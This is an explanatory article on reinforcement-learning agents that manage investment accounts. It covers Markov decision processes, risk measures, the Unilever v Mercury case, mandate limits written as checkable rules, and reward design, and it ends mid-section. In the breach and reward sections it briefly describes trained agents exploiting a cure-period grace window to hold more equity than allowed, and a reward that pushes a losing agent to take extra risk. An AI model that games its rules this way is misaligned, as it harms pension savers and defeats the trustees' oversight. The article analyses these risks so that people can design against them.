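# Reinforcement-Learning Agents That Make Investment Decisions: Mandates, Risk Limits and Oversight

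## What these agents are and what an investment mandate is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions rather than from examples of correct answers. The program, called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a higher total score. Google's AlphaGo used this method to beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and by 2018 the bank JPMorgan was using such an agent to place orders for its clients.

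Managing a whole investment account involves more than placing an order. The manager invests someone else's money, often money that people will live on in retirement, and must follow an investment mandate, which is the written terms on what the manager may buy and how much risk the account may carry.

### One trading day

An agent might manage an account of EUR 100 million, with 50% in shares, 45% in bonds and 5% in cash. Shortly before the market closes, it reads the current holdings, recent prices, some measure of volatility and perhaps a few economic indicators. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment managers, calls this snapshot the state. The agent then chooses an action, which in portfolio work usually means a set of target weights for the next period. If it chooses 48% shares, 47% bonds and 5% cash, the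 account has to sell EUR 2 million of shares and buy EUR 2 million of bonds. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount traded, the two trades cost EUR 2,000 in total.

The next day shares fall by 1% and bonds rise by 0.2%. The account loses EUR 480,000 on its shares and gains EUR 94,000 on its bonds. After the trading cost, it is down EUR 388,000. If the reward is the day's return after costs, the agent receives −0.388%.

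That is a bad score for a good decision, since the account would have lost EUR 410,000 with the old weights. To separate the quality of a decision from luck, many methods train a second function, the critic, alongside the policy (the rule that turns states into actions). The critic predicts the total reward to expect from a given state, and the algorithm scores each action by how far the outcome was above or below that prediction. The critic helps with whatever is predictable, but it cannot predict a fall in share prices. The agent's sensible trade therefore still scores badly on this day, and its merit shows only in the average over many days.

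It takes many trading days to distinguish an agent's skill from chance. Suppose the agent has a real edge of 0.02% a day, or about 5% a year, which would be exceptional for a human manager, and the account's daily return has a standard deviation of 0.5%. It would then take about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, for the average edge to reach two standard errors above zero. (A reward measured against a benchmark would be less noisy.) That is too long to wait, and an untrained agent could lose people's pension savings while it learns. Developers therefore build a simulator from past data and train the agent on thousands of artificial days.

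The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, collects a batch of decisions made under the current policy, then makes each decision more probable if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less probable if it turned out worse. It also removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value, so that one lucky batch changes the policy only a little.

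### The mathematics underneath

The formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The discount factor, γ, determines how much weight an agent gives to future gains and losses. With γ = 0.99 per trading day, a loss 250 trading days away, roughly a year, counts for 8% of the same loss tomorrow. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 98%. If someone sets up an agent for a pension account and leaves γ at a value that suits a computer game, the agent may give little weight to next year's losses.

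"Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends only on the present state, regardless of how the market got there. Markets do not fit this assumption well because much of what matters is hidden, such as other investors' intentions or large orders that have not yet reached the exchange. Halperin and colleagues note that a richer description of the state can often fix this. The other common fix is to give the agent a memory. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a September 2026 research project at the trading firm in which a PPO agent with memory earned more in simulation than the same kind of agent without it.

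The formula above is also only an average. If the reward is the plain return, a policy that earns 5% every year and a policy that earns 30% or loses 20% on a coin toss are equally good. Halperin and colleagues call this standard version risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance. Developers have to account for risk deliberately, either in the reward or as a constraint, and the mandate specifies how much risk is allowed.

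### The mandate and the people around it

A pension fund's trustees or board decide what the money has to achieve, often with help from an investment consultant, and then agree written terms with an asset management firm. The terms state the objective, the permitted assets, and the limits on holdings, risk, losses or trading. The objective is often to match or beat a benchmark, such as a fixed mix of share and bond indices.

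At the asset manager, a portfolio manager decides what to hold and traders carry the decisions out. Compliance staff, who should not answer to the portfolio manager, check orders and holdings against the limits. The custodian, the bank that keeps the securities, may run a second check, and the trustees receive regular reports. A reinforcement-learning agent can take over the portfolio manager's daily decisions or the trader's. It does not take over anyone's contract: the asset manager owes the client exactly what it owed before. Senior traders from firms including Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price made much the same point at a fixed-income conference in Boston, where, as Barnes (2026), in *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*, reported, panellists warned that obligations to clients must govern how far desks automate. ("Buy-side" means firms that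 invest money, as opposed to the banks and brokers that sell them services.)

Mandates use a few standard measures of risk. The examples below use an account of EUR 100 million whose returns have a volatility (standard deviation) of 8% a year, or about 0.5% a day.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that the account exceeds only with a stated small probability | A one-day 99% VaR of EUR 1.2 million: a larger loss on about one day in 100 |
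| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average loss in that worst fraction of cases | On those worst 1% of days the account loses EUR 1.6 million on average |
| Drawdown | The fall from the account's highest value so far | From a peak of EUR 104 million to EUR 98.8 million: 5% |
| Tracking error | The standard deviation of the difference between the account's return and its benchmark's | 2% a year: in about two years out of three the gap stays within 2 percentage points of its average |
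| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility | A 6% return, a 2% risk-free rate and 8% volatility give 0.5 |

These measures disagree more often than newcomers expect, so an agent that does well on one may do badly on another. VaR marks the loss at which the worst days begin, but doesn't measure how much larger the losses on those days can be. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, the CVaR in the example would be about EUR 1.3 million, barely above the VaR. The table gives EUR 1.6 million because real markets produce more extreme days than that distribution predicts. An account can have a tiny tracking error and still lose a third of its value if its benchmark does too. Drawdown depends on the order of returns, so two accounts with the same Sharpe ratio can have very different drawdowns.

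### Three kinds of system

People use "AI trading agent" for programs that have little in common, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

A fixed-rule algorithm does what a person wrote down. The Hudson River Trading project used one as the baseline for its learning agents. The task is to reach a target position by the end of the day. If the short-term forecast is favourable, the rule trades the remaining position divided by the remaining time. If that ratio exceeds a constant β times the stock's volatility, which means time is running short, it trades everything that is left. Otherwise it waits. Anyone can read this rule and work out what it will do.

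An agent trained by reinforcement learning on market data has no such text. The same project trained agents for the task with two algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and PPO. Soft Actor-Critic produced a policy in which small changes in market conditions caused large jumps in trading. The team attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the policy had learned chance patterns in the training data. PPO produced a smoother policy and a higher profit. Both beat the hand-written rule in simulation, but they did not always reach the target position, and PPO tended to stop short. Unlike the hand-written rule, a learned policy contains no instruction to reach the target, so its reliability in doing so depends on how the reward shaped its training.

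A language-model agent connected to a brokerage account follows instructions written in ordinary words. If it is told to reduce exposure when volatility rises dramatically, it has to decide what "dramatically" means and act on that interpretation, as The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) points out. Finance writers mostly mean this kind of agent when they say "agentic". Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, defines the agentic wave of market automation, which follows an electronic wave and a high-frequency one, by its use of software built on large language models. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* describes a more ambitious system, in which roughly 50 AI agents divide up the work of long-term asset allocation, from economic analysis to estimating correlations. Language models are also trained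 with reinforcement learning, which adds to the confusion, but their rewards come mostly from human ratings and tasks such as coding, and not normally from trading profit.

Some systems are borderline cases of reinforcement learning. In deep hedging, for example, a neural network learns to offset the risk of options (contracts whose value depends on another asset's price). The developers simulate many price paths, compute the final profit or loss on each, and adjust the network to reduce a chosen measure of risk. Critics object to calling this reinforcement learning because the method learns from a single result at the end of each path and has no value function and no explicit exploration. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) accepts these points but still classifies the method as reinforcement learning. The label hardly matters to a person who has to approve such a system, because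 a deep-hedging network and a PPO agent both learn from a simulator and can both be wrong wherever the simulator is wrong.

Findings about orders apply to all of these agents. An oversized order moves the price whatever produced it, and a check that stops it works equally well on a learned policy, a language model and a ten-line rule. Findings about overfitting also apply in part, since someone could tune the constant β in the rule above on past data until it fits too well. Language models have a similar problem because they may have read about the test period during training. Findings about badly chosen trading rewards apply only to agents trained on those rewards, and findings about misread instructions apply only to language models.

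One reinforcement-learning agent's success is weak evidence that another will succeed at a different job. An agent that executes orders finishes each one within hours, is scored clearly against a market price, and can learn from thousands of orders. An agent that resets a pension account's portfolio weights once a month has only 240 decisions to learn from after twenty years.

### What firms run in 2026

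Order execution has the best public record. When a client wants to buy or sell a large amount, the broker has to split the order so that it does not push the price against the client. RBC, a Canadian bank, does this for shares with a system called Aiden. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, from the bank's research arm, RBC Borealis, gives an unusually concrete technical account. Aiden observes several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behaviour. It chooses a level of aggressiveness, from doing nothing to trading at once, and a separate component turns that choice into orders. The reward compares the price Aiden achieved with the volume-weighted average price, which is the average over all trades in the period, weighted by size. The developers trained Aiden with PPO in a simulated market, sometimes with several agents competing against one another.

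According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, RBC added a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, in 2022. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports a plan to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

RBC's descriptions of Aiden include no results. RBC promises to improve clients' trading "in a measurable and explainable way" but gives no measurement, and its *Artificial intelligence* page markets Aiden as revolutionary and a first for the industry, also without a figure. The claim that Aiden adapts in real time could mean two things. A policy with frozen parameters responds to new conditions because its inputs change, while a policy that keeps learning changes its own rule, so approval of last month's version does not cover today's. RBC's descriptions do not make clear which kind clients get. NVIDIA's *Financial Services* page also uses the Aiden name for AI agents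 for RBC's research analysts, which are a different kind of system.

In a 2018 talk, Vaslav Glukhov, who led quantitative research for electronic trading in JPMorgan's European region, described an agent named LOXM that chose the size, price and duration of limit orders (orders to trade at a stated price or better). Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock* (2018) records his worry that the bank had to explain the agent's behaviour to clients and regulators, and could not just answer that the machine had learned it. In 2019 the bank launched a related tool for currency trading that used reinforcement learning to assess individual order placements, as JPMorgan's Chi Nzelu explained in Markets Media's *Quick take JPMorgan readies next gen FX algos*. The bank later withdrew that tool because of complexity and trouble interpreting the data, according to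 *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, and moved to simpler models that it could explain to clients more easily. The 2018 talk is therefore poor evidence of what JPMorgan runs today.

JP Morgan reported using machine learning to hedge part of its book of standard index options. In *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging*, Hans Buehler, then the bank's head of equities analytics and one of the inventors of deep hedging, said the desk could quote higher volumes because it had become faster. The article also gives a potential saving of up to 80% in hedging costs for some derivatives. From October 2021 the bank tested deep hedging on cliquets, which are options whose terms reset on a schedule. In *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics*, an executive expected full use within months, but this forecast does not show that the system was deployed.

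*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a PPO agent, trained on simulated prices, on real market data. The agent was competitive with conventional hedges and handled transaction costs more naturally than a model-based hedge. Because it behaved on real data much as it had in the simulator, the simulator's errors carried over into its actual profits and losses. The authors acknowledge that their yearly samples are too small for strong statistical claims.

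Market making means quoting prices to both buyers and sellers and earning the difference. Learning agents have beaten traditional market-making strategies in simulation, but Halperin and colleagues warn that live quoting requires decisions within microseconds, and complex neural networks struggle to work that fast. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes a arrangement that suits this constraint, in which fast, predictable engines do the quoting, reinforcement learning adjusts the engines' parameters within set limits, and language-model assistants advise the human supervisors.

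Portfolio allocation, the use closest to a pension mandate, is still mostly at the research stage. Halperin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Noguer i Alonso and Srivastava in which an agent given only recent prices, such as 50 days of highs, lows and closes, built portfolios that outperformed standard methods. Halperin and colleagues also caution that many studies of trading agents are proofs of concept that leave out real delays, costs and data faults. None of the statements by RBC or JPMorgan describes a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the weights of a client's account under a mandate.

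Retail customers can already delegate more than most institutions do, though to language models. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to AI assistants that analyse portfolios and initiate trades. The News International lists the restrictions that are becoming standard on such services: caps on order size, no withdrawals, no leveraged trades, and human approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. These are the beginnings of a mandate, but the customer writes them alone, without the support of a compliance department. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee have asked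 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission for the agency's view of agentic trading at retail brokers.

St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and some of their bosses see it differently. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior figures at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm say hedging and bond trading are ready for automation, and one official wonders whether a desk of ten traders might become eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise them.

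## Writing the mandate as rules a program can check

Trustees and portfolio managers can leave a mandate partly vague because they can phone each other about unclear cases. An agent that trades every day without approval can't resolve unclear cases this way, so someone has to turn each term into a yes-or-no test and specify what the agent should do when the answer is no.

### The example account

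A pension fund keeps EUR 100 million in an account that may hold an equity fund, a government bond fund and cash. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the fraction of the account in each once a day, shortly before the market closes. The trustees judge the result against a benchmark of 60% equity and 40% government bonds. In the tests below, E, B and C are the fractions in equity, bonds and cash, and σ is the standard deviation of the equity fund's daily return.

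| Term of the mandate | Test | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equity 40–70% | 0.40 ≤ E ≤ 0.70 | Holdings and prices |
| Government bonds 20–60% | 0.20 ≤ B ≤ 0.60 | Holdings and prices |
| Cash 0–20% | 0 ≤ C ≤ 0.20 | Holdings and prices |
| No borrowing or short positions | E + B + C = 1, none below zero | Holdings and prices |
| At most 5% of the account traded a day | Half the sum of the absolute weight changes ≤ 0.05 | Holdings before and after the trade |
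| One-day 99% VaR at most 2% | 2.33 × E × σ ≤ 0.02 | A risk model |
| Review at a 10% drawdown | Value above 90% of its peak | A record of past values |
| Halt at a 15% drawdown | Value above 85% of its peak | A record of past values |

The turnover test halves the sum of absolute weight changes because moving EUR 5 million from equity to bonds changes two weights by 5 points each. A compliance officer who counted the sale and the purchase separately would allow half as much trading under the same written limit.

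The VaR test leaves out bond risk to keep the arithmetic simple. The factor 2.33 comes from the normal distribution, in which losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. With 60% in equity and a daily volatility of 1%, VaR is 1.4% of the account, or EUR 1.4 million.

### What each check depends on

The weight ranges, the borrowing ban and the turnover cap are the easiest terms to check because they depend only on holdings, but they still need definitions. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, requires retail funds to state whether the limits they set themselves refer to net assets or to some other base. "Cash" needs defining too, because the CSSF (2026) lets these funds hold e-money tokens, a form of digital cash, but only while they process investors' payments in and out. A ban on borrowing alone leaves a gap, since derivatives can have the same effect as a loan. A sample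 clause in the CFA Institute's standard guide, *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), prohibits both.

A program can't check a VaR limit until someone chooses a risk model. Suppose the account has 60% in equity. One model might use the past year of data and estimate equity volatility at 1.0% a day, while another uses only the past month and estimates 1.8%. The account's VaR is then 1.4% or 2.5%, so the choice of model determines whether it meets a limit between those figures.

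Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, which covers Norway's sovereign wealth fund, caps annualised expected shortfall (also called CVaR) relative to the benchmark at 3.75%, measured at 97.5% confidence. The central bank's Executive Board must approve the method of calculation. Securities borrowing "may not exceed" 5% of the fund, whereas the chief executive has to organise the management "with the aim that" expected shortfall stays below its ceiling. A program has to distinguish hard limits from aims, and a programmer could easily miss this difference in wording.

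A model can be wrong even when everyone has agreed to use it. Dan diBartolomeo, president of Northfield Information Services, said that VaR models can be "numerically wrong" and "conceptually wrong" for many types of portfolio, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. This is a good reason to keep plain holdings limits alongside the modelled ones, since a limit such as the 70% cap on equity still works when the volatility estimate is badly wrong.

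Drawdown limits depend on the account's highest past value. If the account has peaked at EUR 104 million, the review comes at EUR 93.6 million and the halt at EUR 88.4 million. A pension payment of EUR 5 million lowers the account's value by almost 5% without any loss, so the program should track the value of one unit of the account, as an investment fund does, and ignore money moving in or out. The mandate also needs a rule for resetting the peak. Without one, an agent that restarts after a halt will halt again at once, because the account is still 15% below the old peak.

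No formula settles whether an investment is "prudent". A program can check ethical exclusions by comparing each purchase with a list of banned companies, but people have to draw up the list, and they change their minds. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that critics were furious when a state commission proposed in October 2026 that Norway's fund be allowed to invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons. If the government adopts the proposal, a program with the old list will keep rejecting companies that the fund is allowed to buy. A mandate should name the person who keeps the list and require a date on each version.

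Environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores are already numbers, so a program can check them, but *Beyond ESG Scores* (Li, Ke and Cao, 2026) describes them as noisy, dependent on the provider and sometimes revised after the fact. Li, Ke and Cao instead trained a separate model on incident reports and regulatory sources to estimate the ESG cost of each trade. The model can distinguish buying into a company during a scandal from reducing an existing holding. The trading agents had to keep the average ESG cost within a budget. When static ESG scores replaced this evidence, the results were almost the same as with randomly shuffled scores.

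Even with the better evidence, the methods sometimes exceeded the limits. In a test on 30 large US companies in 2024, all ten methods that Li and colleagues compared went over budget on their worst day. The best of them went over by 74%. The budgets apply to averages, so one bad day does not by itself break them. A pension fund might accept such days if the rule expresses a preference, but it is unlikely to accept them if the rule bans investment in makers of landmines.

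The example account avoids most of these difficulties because its agent can buy only two funds. The trustees pick an equity fund whose exclusions they accept, and a person reviews that choice. The people who decide whether the agent may run at all also remain responsible for judging prudence. Legal bans on market manipulation apply to the account even if the mandate doesn't mention them.

### The Unilever case

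A clause can contain an exact number and still be impossible to check. Mercury Asset Management managed about £1 billion for the Unilever Superannuation Fund, a British company pension scheme. Under terms agreed in 1996, Mercury was to beat a benchmark by 1% a year, measured over three years, with a "downside risk tolerance" of 3% below the benchmark over any four successive quarters.

In 1997 the portfolio returned 9.9% and the benchmark 17.8%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001). Unilever dismissed Mercury in March 1998, when the portfolio was 10.5% behind, according to The Irish Times' *Pension fund test case in court*. Unilever later sued for £130 million. Merrill Lynch owned Mercury by the time the case reached the High Court in London in October 2001.

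According to a briefing on Mondaq, the trustees claimed that Mercury had negligently failed to contain the risk of breaching the 3% tolerance. They did not argue that the figure was a guarantee. They objected to how the manager had combined the shares, not to his choice of them. Their barrister, Jonathan Sumption, told the court that the portfolio's performance was "sensitive to an extreme degree" to whether the manager's judgments about the market were right.

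Merrill replied that Mercury had never received binding targets and that the records of trustees' meetings did not mention a downside tolerance. Merrill also pointed out that Mercury had checked the portfolio with Barra, a standard risk model. During the trial, PLANSPONSOR reported that the judge had suggested a target under this agreement was a "pretty nebulous" concept. People in the industry also disagreed about the clause, and one risk specialist told PLANSPONSOR that the 3% referred to tracking error.

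Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the case, wrote in the pensions magazine IPE that his side had argued the mandate implied an expected tracking error closer to 2% than to the 3.5% or more that the manager had initially adopted. If returns relative to the benchmark follow a normal distribution with an average of +1% a year, a manager with a 3.5% tracking error trails the benchmark by more than 3% in about one year in eight. With a 2% tracking error, this happens in about one year in 44. The clause gave a size of loss and a period but no probability, so a lawyer could defend either portfolio.

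The calculation also assumes that good and bad periods arrive at random, but Mercury trailed its benchmark for eight quarters in a row. Risk models commonly convert a monthly tracking error to a yearly one by multiplying it by √12, and Tapley noted that this is unsafe when bad months tend to follow bad months. A portfolio can therefore pass the model's check and still breach a limit on cumulative losses.

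The parties settled in December 2001, during the trial. Merrill admitted no fault and paid around £70 million, according to press reports. There was no judgment, so the case did not establish what a risk tolerance clause requires. In the view of the law firm CMS, such objectives are targets and not guarantees, so a client would have to prove that a competent manager would not have performed so badly. Someone programming Unilever's clause would have had to choose between a hard limit, a maximum probability of a 3% shortfall, and an alarm that brings in a person, and each choice would have produced a different agent. This is why the example mandate's VaR clause includes its horizon and probability.

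### Active and passive breaches

Suppose the account holds 69.5% equity and 30.5% bonds, and shares rise by 3% overnight while bond prices don't change. Equity is now 70.1% of the account, which is over its cap. This is a passive breach, because nobody has traded. If the agent had bought enough shares to bring equity to 70.1%, the breach would be active.

The CSSF defines passive breaches narrowly for Luxembourg funds. A breach is passive only if it arises for reasons beyond the fund's control or from the exercise of subscription rights. It is active if a software failure caused it, or if someone could have foreseen or avoided it but did not act. These rules do not apply to a separately managed pension account, but they are a useful warning. If an agent ends every day at 69.9% equity, a breach is easy to foresee, and the account's owner might struggle to call it passive.

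The remedy also differs. After an active breach, a Luxembourg fund that invests in liquid assets must correct its holdings as soon as it detects the breach, and someone must compensate it for any loss. If the example agent buys EUR 2 million too much equity and sells it a day later at a price 1% lower, the loss is about EUR 22,000, including trading costs of 0.05% each way. If the price rises instead, the account keeps the profit.

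A fund gets more time to correct a passive breach, because a rushed sale can cost investors more than the breach does. *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which governs retail funds in the EU, requires the fund to make correcting the breach a "priority objective" of its sales, with due regard to investors' interests. The CSSF asks for correction within a reasonable period. A program can't check either standard, so the mandate has to set a cure period in days.

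The two kinds of breach need different instructions. If every breach required an immediate trade, the account would pay to sell each time a small rise in share prices took it over the limit. If every breach came with five days' grace, the agent could raise equity to 75% on Monday and hold it there until Friday without breaking a rule. Training would push the agent towards doing this if it raised the agent's reward.

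The size of the correction also matters. The CFA Institute's sample rule allows at most two business days to bring an asset class back to within half its permitted deviation from target. The agent can meet this rule at the top of the example account's equity range, where going from 71% to 65% takes two days at 5% a day. At the bottom, going from 39% to 50% takes three days, which is too long. The agent would also probably be buying just after a crash, when volatility is high. At a daily volatility of 2%, a 50% equity weight means a VaR of 2.3%, so correcting the passive breach would create an active breach of the VaR limit. Returning only to the nearest limit avoids this in the example account, but requires more frequent small corrections.

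Norway's fund faced a similar choice in 2018. Solsvik reported for Reuters that the fund had to rebalance when its equity share moved more than 4 percentage points from a 70% target, and that the central bank recommended lowering this limit to 2 points and allowing trades to be spread over a longer time.

VaR can exceed its limit when markets become more volatile, even if the holdings don't change. Guidance from the CSSF treats this as a passive breach, but counts any new position that raises VaR further as an active breach. New positions that don't raise VaR are acceptable. A program can apply this rule by rejecting any order that would increase VaR while it is above 2%. According to U.S. Bank, Rule 18f-4, a US rule for funds that use derivatives, requires funds to test VaR daily and return to compliance promptly. Funds still over the limit after five business days must report to their board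 and to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Testing whether the rules conflict

The rules in a mandate can each be sensible but impossible to follow all at once. The simplest part of testing for this is checking that the allowed weights can add up to 100%. They can in the example, because the floors add up to 60% and the caps to 150%.

The VaR limit then removes some of them. Rearranging the formula gives the highest equity weight it allows:

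E ≤ 0.02 / (2.33 × σ)

| Daily equity volatility | Highest equity weight under the VaR limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 86% | The 70% cap applies first |
| 1.43% | 60% | The benchmark's own equity weight only just passes |
| 2.15% | 40% | Only the equity floor itself passes |
| 3.00% | 29% | No permitted allocation passes |

When the daily volatility of shares exceeds about 2.15%, or roughly 34% a year, no portfolio can meet both the 40% floor and the VaR limit. Share markets exceeded that level in late 2008 and in March 2020. Bond risk can lower the threshold. If bonds have a daily volatility of 0.5% and a correlation of 0.3 with shares, the rules conflict once daily share volatility reaches about 1.9%, even with the maximum 20% in cash.

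The mandate must state which rule then gives way. If the equity floor gives way, the agent sells shares after volatility has jumped, often after prices have fallen, and may miss the recovery. Selling also helps only up to a point, because bonds and cash can take up at most 80% of the account. The other 20% stays in equity, and the conflict returns at a daily volatility of about 4.3%. If the VaR limit gives way, the account keeps 40% in equity and its risk exceeds the limit. At a daily volatility of 3%, VaR would be 2.8%, or EUR 2.8 million.

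Under Norges Bank Investment Management's mandate, the chief executive recommends measures when extreme volatility threatens the expected-shortfall limit, and the Executive Board decides. An agent also needs a rule for what to do before a board can meet. In the example account, the 40% equity floor overrides the VaR limit when the two conflict. The agent moves to 40% equity, takes no further risk and alerts the trustees, who may then lower the floor.

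Even when a permitted allocation exists, the agent may be unable to reach it in time. Suppose the account holds 70% equity, the turnover cap lets the agent cut that by at most 5 percentage points a day, and daily volatility jumps from 1.2% to 2.1%. VaR rises from just under 2% to 3.4%, and the agent has to cut equity to about 41%, which takes six trading days. After five days of selling as fast as the cap allows, the account still holds 45% equity and VaR is 2.2%. Under the American timetable, the breach would have to be reported. The trustees can allow at least six days to cure a breach, or they can lift the turnover cap for trades that reduce one and accept the higher trading costs.

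A person can find these conflicts by hand in a portfolio of three holdings. For hundreds of holdings, developers can use an optimiser to search for any allocation that satisfies every limit and report when none exists. They should run this search before training, because training cannot teach an agent to satisfy contradictory rules. The search should cover many combinations of volatility, correlation and starting weights, including the worst in the historical data.

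The drawdown halt needs a separate test. If an account has 70% in equity and bond prices are flat, a fall of about 21% in shares means the account loses 15% and the agent is stopped. The account still has 65% in equity, so it keeps losing money if shares keep falling. Any other breach also goes uncorrected, because the agent that would have corrected it has stopped. The halt clause therefore has to name a person who takes over the trading and state whether that person should hold or reduce the existing positions.

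## Choosing the reward the agent is trained on

The example mandate allows any equity weight from 40% to 70% but does not specify which is best, so the reward determines which weight the agent learns to choose. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the reward, whether or not the trustees would agree to it. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists poorly designed reward functions as a risk of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report because they could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets.

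### Profit, log return and risk aversion

The simplest reward is the day's profit after costs, W_t − W_{t−1}, where W is the value of the account. An agent trained on profit moves to the 70% equity cap whenever it expects shares to beat bonds by more than the cost of trading. It stays there even if volatility triples, because the reward does not account for risk.

The log return, ln(W_t / W_{t−1}), adds up over time to the logarithm of the account's total growth. It gives more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. A steady 5% a year and a yearly coin toss between a 30% gain and a 20% loss have the same average plain return. Their average log returns are 4.9% and 2.0%, so an agent trained on log returns chooses the steady policy.

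Log return still allows more risk than most pension funds want. Economists generalize it with power utility, *W*^(1−*a*) / (1−*a*), where *W* is wealth, a higher *a* means stronger aversion to risk, and *a* = 1 corresponds to the logarithm. *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops a reinforcement-learning method for both logarithmic and power utility. In its market model with a single risky asset, the best weight for that asset is its expected return above the riskless rate, divided by the product of *a* and the asset's variance.

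The trustees can use this formula to choose a. Suppose they expect shares to return 4% a year more than bonds, with a volatility of 16%, and treat bonds as riskless. With a = 1 the formula gives 156% in shares, so the agent would hold the maximum its cap allows. With a = 2.6 it gives 60%, the benchmark's own weight. A trustee who thinks 60% is about right has accepted a risk aversion of about 2.6, given those forecasts.

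### Subtracting a penalty for variance

A developer can also keep profit as the reward and subtract a charge for risk. Halperin and colleagues recommend a version that Ritter proposed in 2017:

R_t = δ_t − (κ/2)(δ_t − μ)²

Here δ_t is the day's change in wealth, μ is an estimate of its average, and κ sets how heavily risk is penalized. With wealth measured as a fraction of the account and κ = 2.6, a loss of 1% gives a reward of about −1.01%, and a loss of 15% gives −17.9%. The penalty is tiny on an ordinary day, but so is the average gain. At 60% equity, the account's expected return is about 0.010% a day higher than it would be in bonds, and the penalty averages about half of that difference.

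The formula penalizes an unexpected gain of 15% as much as a loss of 15%. This does little harm when returns are roughly symmetric. Halperin and colleagues show that, for a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, maximizing the mean minus a variance penalty is equivalent to maximizing a risk-averse investor's expected utility. The returns of strategies that sell options usually fall outside that class.

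### The Sharpe ratio, one day at a time

Trustees often judge managers by the Sharpe ratio, which describes a whole period, whereas an agent learns faster from a reward every day. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), solved this with the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return R_t changes a running estimate of the ratio. The method keeps moving averages of the return, A, and of the squared return, B:

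A_t = A_{t−1} + η(R_t − A_{t−1})

B_t = B_{t−1} + η(R_t² − B_{t−1})

The reward is then:

D_t = [B_{t−1}(R_t − A_{t−1}) − ½A_{t−1}(R_t² − B_{t−1})] / (B_{t−1} − A_{t−1}²)^(3/2)

The constant η sets how quickly old returns lose weight in the averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses about 1/252, which gives the averages a time scale of roughly one trading year.

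Moody and Saffell trained trading systems on this reward to switch between the S&P 500 index and US Treasury bills. They retrained the systems every year on the previous 20 years of data, gave them 84 economic and financial inputs, and charged 0.5% per trade. From 1970 to 1994, a majority vote of their systems had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for Q-learning, another learning method, and 0.34 for holding the index. A Sharpe ratio measured over 25 years has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between the two learning methods could be due to chance.

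If the average return A is positive, the formula's reward peaks at a return of B/A and falls beyond it. For an agent that has averaged 0.05% a day with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the reward peaks at a gain of 0.25%, and a gain of 1% earns the same reward as a loss of 0.5%. After a losing period, A is negative, the sign of the squared term flips, and larger swings in either direction raise the reward. An agent that has done badly therefore has a reason to take more risk, which most trustees don't want from a manager who is behind.

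*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to train on the exact Sharpe ratio instead of the differential Sharpe ratio. In an experiment with PPO, the exact version clearly beat the differential one in the training years. Overfitting remained unsolved, however, and a more precise objective can merely make an agent fit past data more closely.

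Other researchers have changed what counts as risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) compares log return and the differential Sharpe ratio with a similar reward based on downside deviation, which leaves gains out of the risk measure. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) subtracts the square of each day's increase in drawdown from the reward. Because of the squaring, a drawdown that grows by 10 percentage points in one day incurs ten times the penalty of one that grows by 1 point a day for ten days, although the pension fund ends up with the same loss. An agent trained this way has much less reason to avoid a slow decline than a sudden one.

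*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) combines several return and risk terms in a weighted sum and analyses the sum's mathematical properties, such as whether it is differentiable. Those properties help with training but not with choosing the weights. Changing one weight changes the agent's objective, so the trustees should approve the weights along with the rest of the mandate.

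### Tail losses and savings goals

A reward based on CVaR concentrates on the worst outcomes. The agent maximizes the expected return minus λ times the CVaR of the loss L, which for the worst 1% of cases equals:

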